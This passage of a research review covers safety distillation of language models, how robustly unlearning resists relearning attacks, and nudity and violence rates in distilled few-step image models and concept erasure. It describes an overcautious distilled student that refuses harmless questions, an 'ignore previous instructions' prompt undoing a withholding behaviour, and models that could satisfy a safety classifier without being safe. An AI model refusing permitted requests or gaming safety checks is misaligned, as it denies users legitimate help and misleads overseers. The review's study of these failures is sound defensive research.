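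The political pairs gave the student a clear contrast between prompts to answer and prompts to refuse. The borderline examples in the multilingual study, which made students less safe, gave a less consistent signal. o1-mini's replies mixed discussion with caution, and similar-looking prompts could get either a discussion or a plain refusal. This difference may explain why the two results seem to conflict. Difficult examples may help when they make clear which prompts to refuse, but do harm when the student can't learn from them why the teacher treated two prompts differently.

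A student's replies can also get worse in ways that refusal rates don't measure. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, distilled Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that accepts images, from a copy of itself that had been given written safety principles. The student's safety score on one test of risky images rose from 69% to 99%. But in direct comparisons with the original model on another test, its win rate for helpfulness was only 25%, where 50% would mean no change. Its replies became short and repetitive. When asked about training circus elephants, the original model described the common methods and condemned them, while the student opened by saying it couldn't help.

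The principles made the teacher's replies shorter and more cautious, and reverse KL then concentrated the student on that narrow range. The student wasn't copying the wording of the principles, which hardly appeared in its replies. Adding forward KL at positions where the teacher was uncertain restored much of the helpfulness but lost most of the safety gains.

Wen and colleagues explain the collapse by treating safety and expressiveness as two directions in the space of possible replies, with an overlap of ρ between them:

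change in expressiveness ≈ [ ρ / (1 − ρ²) ] · push towards safety

If the directions are unrelated, ρ is 0 and expressiveness doesn't change. If ρ is −0.5, about two-thirds of the push also acts against expressiveness. This describes the problem well, but it assumes that the two directions oppose each other, so it isn't independent evidence of the cause.

Their fix, COPSD, changes the teacher before distillation. They fine-tune it with the safety principles visible to it, on a mix of the original model's normal answers and safe answers from stronger models, which the original model rewrites in its own style. On-policy distillation then uses this less overcautious teacher. The new student's win rates against the original Qwen3-VL-4B were 78% for safety and 81% for helpfulness, and its score on a visual math test fell by only about 2 points.

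The stronger models' answers probably explain part of that improvement. On another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ordinary fine-tuning without on-policy distillation already reached 84% for helpfulness. On InternVL-3.5-8B, COPSD was safer than a standard on-policy method but slightly less helpful. Training the teacher for five passes through its data instead of two lowered the Qwen3-VL student's safety win rate from 78% to 56%.

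### What the successful methods have in common

The more successful methods train a student on text close to what it would write anyway, usually by correcting its current replies. They also include harmless prompts or correct only a few tokens, to protect ordinary helpfulness. SafeSteer and Shang and colleagues use reverse KL, OPSA mixes reverse and forward KL, and EOPSA uses forward KL, so the direction of KL probably isn't what makes these methods work.

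The teacher does not have to be larger than the student. A copy of the student can be enough if an instruction or steering reliably makes it refuse, and SafeLM improved students several times its size. But self-distillation mostly strengthens refusals that a model can already produce, which is why Li and colleagues say SafeSteer would not suit a purely pretrained model. A separate teacher avoids that limit, but its users must trust that nobody has tampered with it.

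Nearly all of this evidence comes from models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. *PolicyAlign* (2026), which also distills a model's behavior under a written policy, reports fewer successful attacks and less over-refusal than other training methods in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues test models of up to 32 billion. The leading commercial models are far larger, which could make safety easier or harder to distill. Larger models may have more reliable refusals to build on, as OPSA's results for Qwen suggest, but they also start with fewer failures to correct. Shang and colleagues had only one safety-pretrained teacher to test, and its advantage was smaller in the Llama students.

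The safety scores also rely heavily on automatic classifiers. The deliberative alignment study used Llama Guard to filter the training examples and again in the later reinforcement learning and evaluation, so students could learn to satisfy that classifier without becoming equally safe by other standards. A developer using one of these methods would need a different judge for the final test, which would also need to include harmless requests and check the model after further fine-tuning.

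## Does distillation make unlearning harder to reverse?

Distillation can make unlearning much harder to reverse if the student starts from random weights and the teacher's outputs reveal little of what it unlearned. In small experiments, such students relearned a removed skill almost as slowely as models that had never encountered it. However, developers often build students from existing models, and distillation probably gives much less protection when the student's weights already contain the knowledge.

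### Suppressed and absent knowledge

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous knowledge, but the knowledge stays in its weights. Unlearning aims to remove it, which matters most for open-weight models because anyone can retrain them. A developer typically fine-tunes the model on a forget set, which contains the unwanted knowledge, and a retain set, which covers skills worth keeping. One method, gradient difference (GradDiff), makes the model worse at predicting the forget set while preserving its predictions on the retain set. Another, maximizing entropy (MaxEnt), trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on forget-set text. A third, representation misdirection (RMU), pushes the model's internal activations on that text in a random direction.

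Unlearning methods mostly suppress knowledge rather than remove it. Proud and Fram (2026), in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, used RMU, an unlearning method, to make Qwen3-8B worse at writing Perl, a programming language. In five runs, they cut its success rate by about half while keeping damage to other skills within set limits. Fine-tuning on just eight examples then restored at least half of the lost performance every time.

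Facts can also survive in a form that the usual test misses. After stronger RMU edits, two Qwen3 models' accuracy in choosing the right completion for a geography fact fell to between 47% and 60%. When Proud and Fram instead asked the models to judge each candidate answer with a yes or no, the right answer ranked first every time. They conclude that applying unlearning to a finished model isn't currently enough on its own to support a safety case for open weights.

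The usual test for suppressed knowledge is a relearning attack, which fine-tunes the model on the forget set and tracks how fast the skill returns. Speed matters because any model will eventually learn a skill, such as writing Perl, if it trains on enough examples. If the model learns as slowly as one that never had the skill, that is evidence that the knowledge is absent rather than suppressed.

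### Imitating a model that never knew

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, checked whether a model with perfectly unlearned behavior would pass such a test. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean as the skill to remove. They also trained an "oracle", an identical network, on only the English. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's probabilities on both languages until the KL divergence between the two was close to zero. At that point, the bilingual model's outputs showed no more knowledge of Korean than the oracle's did.

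But when Lee and colleagues fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, the bilingual model relearned it much faster. They got the same result with a 300-million-parameter model trained to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

A second student, randomly initialized and trained to match the same oracle, relearned at close to the oracle's speed. Both students had the same teacher, training text and formula, and they produced nearly the same outputs, so the difference in relearning speed came from their starting weights.

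The attacks were fairly demanding. Lee and colleagues tried ten learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights, and counted whichever attack worked best at each point. A gentle attack can make a model look safer than it is. In one of Proud and Fram's gentlest attacks, 82% of the recovered Perl skill disappeared when they tested the model at the lower numerical precision that released models normally use. At higher learning rates, almost all of the recovered skill remained.

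### Using an ordinary unlearned teacher

A developer who already had an oracle would not need unlearning, so Lee and colleagues replaced the oracle with models unlearned by GradDiff, MaxEnt and RMU. MaxEnt worked well as a first step, raising the language model's loss on Korean (its average error in predicting the next token) from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the 12.45 expected from guessing evenly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. In the arithmetic model, accuracy at multiplication and division fell from 87% to 1%, while accuracy at addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 80%.

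They then distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialized student of the same size, using forward KL on the original training text. That text still included Korean, but the MaxEnt teacher gave nearly even probabilities on it, so its student could learn almost nothing from the Korean. In both the language and arithmetic experiments, every student relearned more slowly than its teacher, and some came close to a model trained on filtered data. The RMU student in the arithmetic experiment did less well; its teacher had kept only 62% accuracy at addition and subtraction and still got 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems right.

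Filtering the data before pretraining would also keep the knowledge out of the model, but it requires searching the whole dataset for unwanted text, while unlearning needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

### Damaging the weights and repairing them

Training a student from random weights is expensive. Lee and colleagues' cheaper method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), starts with a damaged copy of the unlearned teacher. Each weight in the copy becomes

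new weight = (1 − α) · unlearned weight + α · β · N

where N is random noise of the kind used to initialize a network, α sets how much of the original weight to replace and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.30 give 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.06 × 0.30 = 0.218. Setting both α and β to 1 erases the old weights completely and gives an ordinary random start.

The damaged copy then trains on the teacher's probabilities until it regains at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once. The amount of noise turned out to matter much less than α, so most of the protection seems to come from shrinking the old weights. To measure that protection, Lee and colleagues compared how well the models performed the forgotten skill after an attack:

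robustness = (UNDO − unlearned only) / (filtered − unlearned only)

A score of 0 means UNDO added nothing, and 1 means the model resisted relearning as well as one trained on filtered data. In the language experiment, robustness rose roughly in proportion to the compute used for repair, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. In the arithmetic experiment, a meaningful gain required an α of at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched data filtering with 60% to 80% of the compute. After 500 steps of relearning, it was also more robust than sharpness-aware minimization and RepNoise, two methods designed to resist such attacks.

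The results were weaker on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which tests knowledge that could help someone build weapons. Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters, and set α to 0.25 and β to 0, which shrinks every weight by a quarter and adds no noise. UNDO slowed the relearning of both biological and cyber knowledge, with either MaxEnt or RMU as the first unlearning step. But accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about 5 points on average, and other methods offered a similar balance of safety and ability.

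Damaging the model more would probably have given more protection, but the researchers couldn't repair the extra damage. The original Gemma scored 55% on MMLU. After distillation, it scored 49% with α = 0.25, 37% with α = 0.35 and 25% with α = 0.6, which is no better than guessing on a test with four choices. The researchers attribute this to too little training data, as they distilled on only 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount Gemma was originally trained on. This is plausible, because the smaller models had needed about 20% to 35% of their pretraining data at α = 0.6. For Gemma, that share would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, which only a large developer could afford.

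### Why the starting weights matter

Two networks can give the same outputs while having very different weights. When the bilingual model learned to imitate the oracle, training changed its weights only as much as needed to change its outputs. The model could suppress its Korean without losing the underlying ability, and later fine-tuning only had to undo the suppression. A randomly initialized student has no Korean to suppress, and it learns only what the teacher's outputs lead it to learn. *Distillation robustifies unlearning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares this to an algebra teacher who pretends not to know algebra, so the students never learn it.

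The same post suggests that this protection could take little extra work, because companies already distill their production models and could unlearn dangerous knowledge first. But that depends on whether the student's starting weights already contain the knowledge. R1's students, for example, started from Qwen and Llama checkpoints, so unlearning R1 first would not have removed what those checkpoints had already learned. Few-step image models have the same problem because they usually start as copies of their teachers.

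Shang and colleagues tried to use distillation to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Zephyr-7B, an ordinary chat model. The teacher was a model from the Deep Ignorance project, whose developers had filtered that material out of its pretraining data. They compared the distilled student with a version of Zephyr unlearned with RMU, before and after fine-tuning on grade-school math. Lower scores on the biology test mean more forgetting.

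| Model | Biology before | Biology after | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ignorance teacher | 24.6 | 25.2 | 42.2 |
| Zephyr, RMU | 28.1 | 36.3 | 56.9 |
| Zephyr, distilled | 31.3 | 32.0 | 51.4 |

After fine-tuning on harmless data, the distilled Zephyr kept its unlearning much better than the RMU version did, but someone trying to recover the knowledge would train on biology. The distilled Zephyr might not withstand such a deliberate attack, because in a very similar experiment, the bilingual model that imitated an oracle quickly relearned Korean.

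A prompt is an even weaker test than harmless fine-tuning. *DUET* (2026) describes a student distilled from a model prompted to withhold facts about Harry Potter. An instruction to ignore previous instructions largely undid this behavior in the prompted model but not in the student. The student's behavior is therefore harder to reverse with a prompt, but this doesn't show whether the facts are still in its weights.

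Knowledge that a model acquired late may be easier to remove. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead*, studied models fine-tuned on facts about invented authors. Their method, SHIFT, makes a temporary copy of the model, moves its weights halfway back to their pre-fine-tuning values, and briefly retrains it on facts about the invented authors it should retain. SHIFT uses the change in the copy's predictions to estimate how an oracle would answer, then trains the original model towards that estimate.

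Luong and Chen attacked the resulting model by retraining it on half of the forgotten authors and testing it on the other half. On a scale from 0 to 1, its scores stayed within 0.008 of those of an oracle that had undergone the same attack. This is a good test for suppressed facts because the retraining didn't supply the answers. But SHIFT needs a checkpoint from before the model learned the unwanted facts, which may not exist for knowledge picked up during pretraining, such as most biology.

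### When the outputs give the knowledge away

Even a randomly initialized student can pick up a skill that was poorly suppressed in the teacher. In their forum post, Lee and colleagues report that they made a small story-writing model unlearn how to tell stories involving trees and distilled it into such a student, but the student was still vulnerable to relearning. They suspect that when a skill is poorly suppressed, the teacher's probabilities can still contain enough information for the student to reconstruct it.

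Filtering the distillation text isn't enough if the teacher is an ordinary model, because its output probabilities can still reveal the removed information. Suppose a company has data centers in two cities and wants a student to learn about only one of them. A developer could remove every sentence about the secret site, but given the text "The company's data center is in", the teacher will assign high probability to both cities, and the student will learn about both from that harmless sentence.

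Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, demonstrated this sort of leak with labels that a student couldn't work out for itself. They assigned points at random to three classes and had a teacher memorize the assignments. A student trained on the correct classes for 60% of the points got about 30% of the remaining points right, roughly what guessing would give. A student trained on the teacher's full probabilities for the same 60% got about half of the remaining points right.

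A similar experiment used small transformers, the kind of network behind language models. When the researchers smoothed the teacher's probabilities, which makes small differences between unlikely answers easier to learn from, some students recovered every memorized answer they hadn't seen. When the researchers sharpened the probabilities until only the top answer counted, the students learned nothing extra. These teachers hadn't unlearned anything, so the results are stronger evidence against relying on filtered distillation data than against UNDO. Subliminal learning, in which a trait passes through data that seems unrelated to it, is a more extreme case.

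### Is it better than filtering?

One commenter on the forum post argued that distilling an RMU model is much like filtering the data. If RMU makes a model produce noise on harmful text and behave normally otherwise, it is acting as a classifier, and a developer could instead train a classifier on the same few labels and use it to filter the data. The researchers replied that small changes in the teacher's predictions on harmless text might also matter, but they hadn't tested this. If the commenter is right, UNDO saves fewer labels than it seems to.

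The same reader called UNDO's results underwhelming because reaching 50% robustness took around 30% of the compute needed to train from scratch. But the reader accepted that a smaller run could be a useful trial before a company commits to a full distillation.

The reader also suggested using unlearning during pretraining, and Glarou and Jaggi (2026) have since tried this in *DETER*. They removed the most medical fifth of a collection of web text and pretrained models on the rest. Every 50 steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. They counted how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be trained on before it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. The table gives results for models with about a billion parameters. The last two columns show how much worse each model was than the unfiltered one on general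 text and on biology questions.

| Method | Tokens to catch up | General loss | Biology loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | −0.02 | +0.44 |
| Filtering single tokens | 0.23 million | +0.06 | +1.01 |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | 0.15 million | +0.06 | +1.13 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression | 2.09 million | +0.01 | +0.59 |

Relearning took about 20 times as much training after suppression during pretraining as after filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. So a developer can do better than matching filtered data, the standard Lee and colleagues used for UNDO. The attack still needed only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining. It is unclear whether a fresh student distilled from such a model would be equally resistant. If the extra resistance lies in the weights and not the outputs, distillation could lose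 it, just as it loses a hidden ability in Korean.

Other researchers are trying to make unlearning last without distillation. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports on 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. The attack usually reversed only the unlearning that happened after the model's loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. Proud and Fram's easily reversed edits don't necessarily contradict this, because Proud and Fram allowed more damage than that.

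*RepSelect* (Sondej, 2026) restricts each update to parts of the model's internal activity that are specific to the forget set. After relearning attacks, this lowered the probability of the forgotten answers 4 to 40 times as much as five common methods did. UNDO wasn't one of the five, so the results don't show whether it or RepSelect gives more protection for the same compute.

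## Are few-step image models less safe than their teachers?

Few-step image models are sometimes less safe than their teachers. In the most direct test so far, two few-step students produced nudity more often than their teachers, by 7 to 12 percentage points. But one of those students produced violent images less often than its teacher, and another study's results for the same pair depend on the classifier used. Image models don't decline requests the way chat models do. Any restraint in their weights only makes unsafe images less likely, so researchers estimate it by generating thousands of images and counting the unsafe ones.

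### How a few-step student learns

Adversarial diffusion distillation (ADD), the method behind Stability AI's SD3.5 Turbo, gives the student two training signals. Sauer, Lorenz and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diffusion Distillation*, start from a pretrained image model, because a student with random weights failed completely. They add noise to a real picture, and the student tries to remove all of it in one jump, which gives a picture x. The student's loss is

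loss = −D(x) + 2.5 · c · (x − y)²

The second term is the teacher-matching loss. Training adds fresh noise to x, because the teacher has only learned to work on noisy pictures, and the frozen teacher removes that noise to give y. If the student's pixel is 0.5 and the teacher's is 0.8, the squared difference is 0.09, and training moves the student towards 0.8. The factor c sets how much each noise level counts.

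D(x) is a score from the discriminator, a network that learns alongside the student to tell real pictures from the student's. Leaving out a stabilizing term, the discriminator's own loss is

max(0, 1 − D(real)) + max(0, 1 + D(x))

The discriminator minimizes its loss by scoring real pictures above 1 and the student's below −1. If a real picture scores 0.4 and the student's scores −0.3, the discriminator's loss is 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. The student lowers its own loss by making pictures that look more real to the discriminator, which raises the −0.3. Blurry averages are easy to spot, so this pushes the student towards sharp pictures.

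Much of an ADD student's ability to match prompts seems to come from the discriminator. In a small test with one-step students, Sauer and colleagues scored how well the pictures matched their prompts. The score was 0.315 with the discriminator alone, 0.076 with teacher-matching alone and 0.319 with both. An ADD student therefore learns from the real pictures as well as from its teacher, and the content of those pictures could affect what it tends to draw. *SDXL-Lightning* (2024) adds that a discriminator alone doesn't make the student follow its teacher's path from noise to picture, so the student can lose some of the teacher's variety.

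*Fast High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (Sauer, Boesel and colleagues, 2024) introduces LADD, in which the discriminator treats images generated by the teacher, instead of real pictures, as its real examples. The discriminator judges images using the teacher's internal features and works on latents, the compressed form in which these models handle images, while ADD's discriminator needs full pixels. With teacher-generated examples, adding a separate loss for matching the teacher brought no benefit. The student, SD3-Turbo, matched its teacher's image quality in four steps instead of 50, but it followed prompts less closely and sometimes overlooked negations.

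Shortcut distillation for flow matching (SCFM) has no discriminator. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcutting Pre-trained Flow Matching Diffusion Models is Almost Free Lunch*, train the student to cover two small steps in one. For steps of size d₁ and d₂ with velocities v₁ and v₂, the student's target is

v = (d₁ · v₁ + d₂ · v₂) / (d₁ + d₂)

For example, if the two steps are 0.25 each, with velocities of −1.2 and −0.8, the target is their average, −1.0. One step of 0.5 at that velocity ends in the same place. The frozen teacher supplies 40% of the targets. The rest come from a running average of the student's own weights, so the student learns longer jumps by combining shorter ones it has already learned. Training a three-step version of FLUX Dev, a 12-billion-parameter model, this way took less than a day on one processor.

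The methods also treat guidance differently. ADD and LADD build guidance into the student's weights, so in the earlier example the student would learn to predict the guided value of 0.55 directly. Users can't reduce that guidance afterward, and Ziv and Sharif say that the developers of SD3.5 Turbo and FLUX Schnell haven't disclosed its strength. SCFM trains the student across a range of guidance strengths, so users can still choose one.

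### Nudity

In October 2026, Ziv and Sharif published a comparison of two students with their known teachers. They picked 1,000 prompts at random from NSFW-56k, a public collection of sexually explicit prompts, and generated five images for each. They checked the images with two automated detectors. NudeNet detects exposed body parts, while SD-Checker, a filter that came with earlier versions of Stable Diffusion, measures how closely an image resembles a fixed list of unsafe concepts.

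The table gives the percentage of images that each detector flagged and the percentage of prompts for which it flagged at least one image in five. The second figure is closer to what a persistent user would experience.

| Model | NudeNet, images | NudeNet, any of five | SD-Checker, images | SD-Checker, any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large (teacher) | 24.3 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 81.5 |
| SD3.5 Turbo (student) | 32.3 | 58.7 | 66.5 | 86.7 |
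| FLUX Dev (teacher) | 25.6 | 55.7 | 61.1 | 85.7 |
| FLUX SCFM (student) | 32.8 | 63.9 | 70.7 | 90.2 |
| FLUX Schnell (teacher undisclosed) | 23.5 | 51.9 | 56.2 | 80.2 |

Both students scored worse than their teachers on every measure. The share of images NudeNet flagged was about a third higher for the SD3.5 student than for its teacher, and 28% higher for the FLUX student. With 1,000 prompts, these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The absolute rates are less certain, since SD-Checker flagged roughly twice as many images as NudeNet did.

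When each prompt was used to generate five images, more prompts produced at least one flagged image after distillation. Among prompts with any image flagged by NudeNet, the average number of flagged images also rose, from 2.3 to 2.8 for SD3.5 and from 2.3 to 2.6 for FLUX. The images may have become more explicit too. When Ziv and Sharif ranked the SD3.5 images by their resemblance to SD-Checker's unsafe concepts, 77% of those above a high cutoff came from the student.

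FLUX Schnell, the most widely used student in the table, scored slightly better than FLUX Dev. That comparison is useful for choosing between the two, but it is weak evidence about distillation because Schnell's teacher is undisclosed. FLUX Dev is itself distilled from FLUX Pro, a closed model, to handle guidance in a single run. If Schnell's teacher was FLUX Pro or another unreleased model, it could have been much safer than Schnell or less safe. Ziv and Sharif left Schnell out of their main comparison for this reason.

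That leaves SD3.5 Turbo as the only released product with a known teacher, since FLUX SCFM is a research model built using Cai and colleagues' method. FLUX SCFM is still useful evidence because the rates rose even though its training had no discriminator.

### Violence

The violence results are less consistent than the nudity results. Ziv and Sharif used violent prompts from *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (2025), a benchmark of risky image requests, and a different automated classifier. FLUX SCFM was again less safe than its teacher, FLUX Dev, with 59.7% of its images flagged compared with 54.6%. But the classifier flagged fewer images from SD3.5 Turbo (56.4%) than from its teacher, SD3.5 Large (62.3%). Turbo also had a smaller share of prompts with at least one flagged image in five (74.8%, compared with 79.7% for Large). Ziv and Sharif describe their violence results as consistent with those for nudity,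 but they report the teachers and students in separate tables and don't discuss this reversal.

FLUX Schnell also changed places. It scored 59.7% on violence, about 5 points worse than FLUX Dev, after scoring better on nudity.

The difference may be because SD3.5 Large suppressed violent content less than sexual content before distillation. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* tested eight open models and found that some, including the earlier Stable Diffusion 3, toned down explicit sexual content even when the prompt asked for it directly, but it found no similar reduction for other kinds of risky content. This doesn't explain why Turbo improved or why FLUX SCFM got worse.

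### A second comparison of the SD3.5 models

Leng, Chu and colleagues tested both SD3.5 models in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (March 2026), a study of image generators built on language models. They generated ten images for each of 1,184 prompts covering sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political content. On 30 long, detailed prompts, their main classifier, OpenAI's Moderation API, marked 28% of the teacher's images as unsafe and 20% of the student's.

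The table shows the percentage of images judged unsafe in two further sets of results. In the first pair of columns, an external filter removed some images, which were counted as safe, and the Moderation API judged the rest. In the second pair, another classifier, Unsafe Diffusion, judged the images.

| Prompts | Large, filter and API | Turbo, filter and API | Large, Unsafe Diffusion | Turbo, Unsafe Diffusion |
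|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P (220) | 2.9 | 2.0 | 10.7 | 4.7 |
| Lexica (404) | 7.3 | 3.4 | 18.7 | 21.6 |
| 4chan (500) | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 7.6 |
| Template (30) | 27.7 | 20.3 | 41.0 | 43.0 |
| TemplateLong (30) | 19.0 | 15.0 | 38.3 | 33.7 |

Turbo looks safer than Large on all five sets with the filter and the API, but on only two with Unsafe Diffusion. Weighted by the number of prompts, the averages are 5.4% for Large and 3.0% for Turbo in the first comparison, and 10.9% and 13.4% in the second. The filter may account for some of this reversal. If the filter caught more of Turbo's unsafe images than Large's, Turbo would look safer even if it generated just as many.

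Leng and colleagues have reason to prefer the Moderation API. On 400 images labeled by two people, it matched their labels 89.2% of the time, compared with 73.5% for Unsafe Diffusion and 59.0% for SD-Checker. SD-Checker supplied half of Ziv and Sharif's nudity scores, but the 400 images came from prompts about violence, hate and politics as well as sex, so the 59.0% may understate how well it recognizes nudity. Ziv and Sharif cite earlier work in which both of their detectors agreed with human judgments, but they did not have people check their own images, partly to avoid exposing anyone to explicit material.

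Damaged images also make these scores harder to interpret. Many of the 4chan prompts are crude forum posts, and the SD3.5 models often produced garbled shapes or a picture of the text itself. On 50 of these prompts, 80% of Large's images were damaged in this way, compared with 66% of Turbo's. Across all the models tested, the Moderation API marked 99.4% of damaged images from unsafe prompts as safe, so a model can get a better safety score by failing to draw what the user asked for. Turbo produced about 1.7 times as many intact images as Large, which could explain its higher 4chan score from Unsafe Diffusion. But the Moderation API flagged Turbo's images less often than Large's, even though more of them were intact.

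The two studies don't directly contradict each other on nudity, because Leng and colleagues don't report results for sexual prompts separately from other prompts. But their results are a reason not to treat Turbo's higher nudity rate as a general loss of safety.

### Running the same model for fewer steps

Ziv and Sharif also tested whether taking fewer steps, without any distillation, makes a model less safe. They gave each model one suggestive prompt and made 200 images at each step count, reusing the same starting noise. They used CLIP, a model that compares images with text, to measure how close the images were to the word "nudity". The average similarity rose from 0.239 at 50 steps to 0.261 at eight for FLUX Dev, and from 0.231 at eight steps to 0.248 at one for SD3.5 Turbo.

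The 9% and 7% increases are in a similarity score, not in the number of images containing nudity. A test on the 1,000 explicit prompts is easier to interpret. The researchers cut both teachers to 16 steps, which still produced coherent pictures.

| Model | Steps | NudeNet, images | NudeNet, any of five | SD-Checker, images | SD-Checker, any of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large | 28 | 24.3 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 81.5 |
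| SD3.5 Large | 16 | 24.9 | 53.9 | 55.7 | 83.7 |
| FLUX Dev | 50 | 25.6 | 55.7 | 61.1 | 85.7 |
| FLUX Dev | 16 | 28.1 | 58.9 | 61.2 | 84.2 |

Most of the rates rose, but only by 0.1 to 3.2 points, and one fell. The changes on violent images were also small, at about 2 points for SD3.5 Large and 1 point for FLUX Dev. Ziv and Sharif report that NudeNet's rate rose by about 10% on average, but that average includes two models with erased concepts. The average relative rise for the two ordinary models is about 6%.

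Step count alone explains little of the gap in NudeNet rate between SD3.5 Large and Turbo. Cutting Large's steps by nearly half raised its rate by 0.6 points, while Turbo's rate was 8 points higher than Large's. For FLUX, the corresponding figures are 2.5 and 7.2 points. However, the students ran at only four steps, which is too few for an ordinary teacher to produce coherent images, so a fair comparison at that setting isn't possible.

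### Possible causes

Nobody has established why the students produced more nudity. Some of the FLUX gap may come from different guidance settings rather than from distillation. Ziv and Sharif used each model's recommended guidance, 3.5 for FLUX Dev and 5 for FLUX SCFM. Stronger guidance makes a model follow its prompt more closely, and these prompts asked for explicit images. In a separate analysis, Ziv and Sharif measured how much the word "nudity" changed each model's predictions. The change was about 40% larger for the student at 5 than for the teacher at 3.5, but nearly the same at equal guidance. The guidance strength fixed in SD3.5 Turbo's weights could similarly account for some of that model's gap.

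Explicit training pictures remain a possible cause for SD3.5 Turbo but are a less likely one for FLUX SCFM. Ziv and Sharif trained FLUX SCFM on LAION-Pop, a public image collection, after removing every picture with an "unsafe" score of 0.2 or more. The filter kept over 90% of the collection. It may have missed some explicit pictures, but the case resembles chat models that lose refusals after training on harmless text. Like many of those experiments, this one had no control model given ordinary fine-tuning on the same data.

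Greater capability doesn't explain the gap well either. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* found that more capable image models tended to produce more risky content, but both students scored slightly below their teachers on a general image quality test. Reduced variety is a more plausible explanation, at least for Turbo. Sauer and colleagues noticed that their ADD student's pictures were less varied than its teacher's. If most of a teacher's pictures for a prompt are explicit and a few are not, a student that drops the unusual ones will produce nudity more often. This fits SD3.5 Turbo's larger number of flagged images per prompt, but a general shift towards nudity would produce the same pattern. Cai and colleagues believe that SCFM preserves more variety, though they didn't measure it.

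The guidance explanation would be the easiest to check. Running FLUX SCFM at a guidance of 3.5 or FLUX Dev at 5 on the same prompts would show how much of the 7-point gap remains when the settings match, with no new training required.

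## Does concept erasure work on few-step image models?

Concept erasure works on few-step image models, but methods designed for slower models usually leave more unwanted content in a few-step student than in its teacher. With the best-known method, ESD, the share of test images flagged for nudity fell to 8.2% for SD3.5 Large but only to 15.0% for its student, SD3.5 Turbo. A newer method built for few-step models reduced Turbo's share to 3.2%. Even then, prompts designed to defeat the erasure often succeed. Tests on older full-step models suggest this is partly because many edits teach a model to avoid a concept without removing it.

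### How erasure changes a model

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) uses guidance in reverse. When the prompt names the unwanted concept, ESD trains the model to move its prediction away from that concept instead of towards it:

loss = ( v(z, c) − [ v₀(z, ∅) − η · ( v₀(z, c) − v₀(z, ∅) ) ] )²

Here z is a noisy picture, c is the concept (such as "nudity") and ∅ is an empty prompt. The model being trained predicts the velocity v, and a frozen copy of the original predicts v₀. The concept direction, v₀(z, c) − v₀(z, ∅), is what the concept adds to the prediction. η sets how far the target lies beyond the unprompted prediction.

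Suppose the frozen copy predicts 0.2 for a pixel without the prompt and 0.3 with it. If η is 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The model being edited starts at 0.3, so its prediction has to fall by 0.2, which is twice the difference between the frozen copy's two predictions. *CRCE* (2025) describes ESD as self-distillation, because the model being edited is trained on targets computed from a frozen copy of itself.

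The training takes only 200 updates in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026). The ESD-x version changes only the layers that connect the text to the image, while ESD-u changes the network more broadly. *Efficient Fine-Tuning and Concept Suppression for Pruned Diffusion Models* (2024) uses ESD-x for artistic styles and ESD-u for explicit content.

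Unified Concept Editing (UCE) needs no training. It solves a least-squares problem for the weights that process the prompt, so that the unwanted phrase produces the output of a harmless one while other chosen phrases keep nearly the same output. The calculation takes a few seconds, according to *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026). Few-step distillation changes how the model responds to noisy images. ESD depends on that response, whereas UCE uses no images.

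A third method, EraseAnything, is designed for flow-matching models such as FLUX. As *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) explains, it trains a LoRA, partly by reducing the model's attention to the unwanted word.

ESD and UCE date from an older generation of image models. *Double Projections* left ESD out of its FLUX tests because ESD was written for models that predict noise rather than velocity. Ziv and Sharif used the velocity version of ESD described above and tuned its settings for each model. ESD then worked well on the full-step teachers, so the newer architecture alone can't explain its weaker results on students.

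### Erasing after distillation

Editing the finished student is the most practical option because it requires only the released weights. Ziv and Sharif did this with all three methods and tested the edited models on the same 1,000 explicit prompts they had used to compare unedited models. The table gives the percentage of images that NudeNet flagged, with the relative reduction in brackets.

| Model | Unedited | ESD | EraseAnything | UCE |
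|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5 Large (teacher) | 24.3 | 8.2 (−66%) | 14.8 (−39%) | 18.5 (−24%) |
| SD3.5 Turbo (student) | 32.3 | 15.0 (−53%) | 29.9 (−7%) | 22.5 (−30%) |
| FLUX Dev (teacher) | 25.6 | 5.7 (−78%) | 8.2 (−68%) | 21.1 (−18%) |
| FLUX SCFM (student) | 32.8 | 8.4 (−74%) | 16.3 (−50%) | 27.8 (−15%) |
| FLUX Schnell (teacher undisclosed) | 23.5 | 17.9 (−24%) | 16.1 (−32%) | 18.2 (−22%) |

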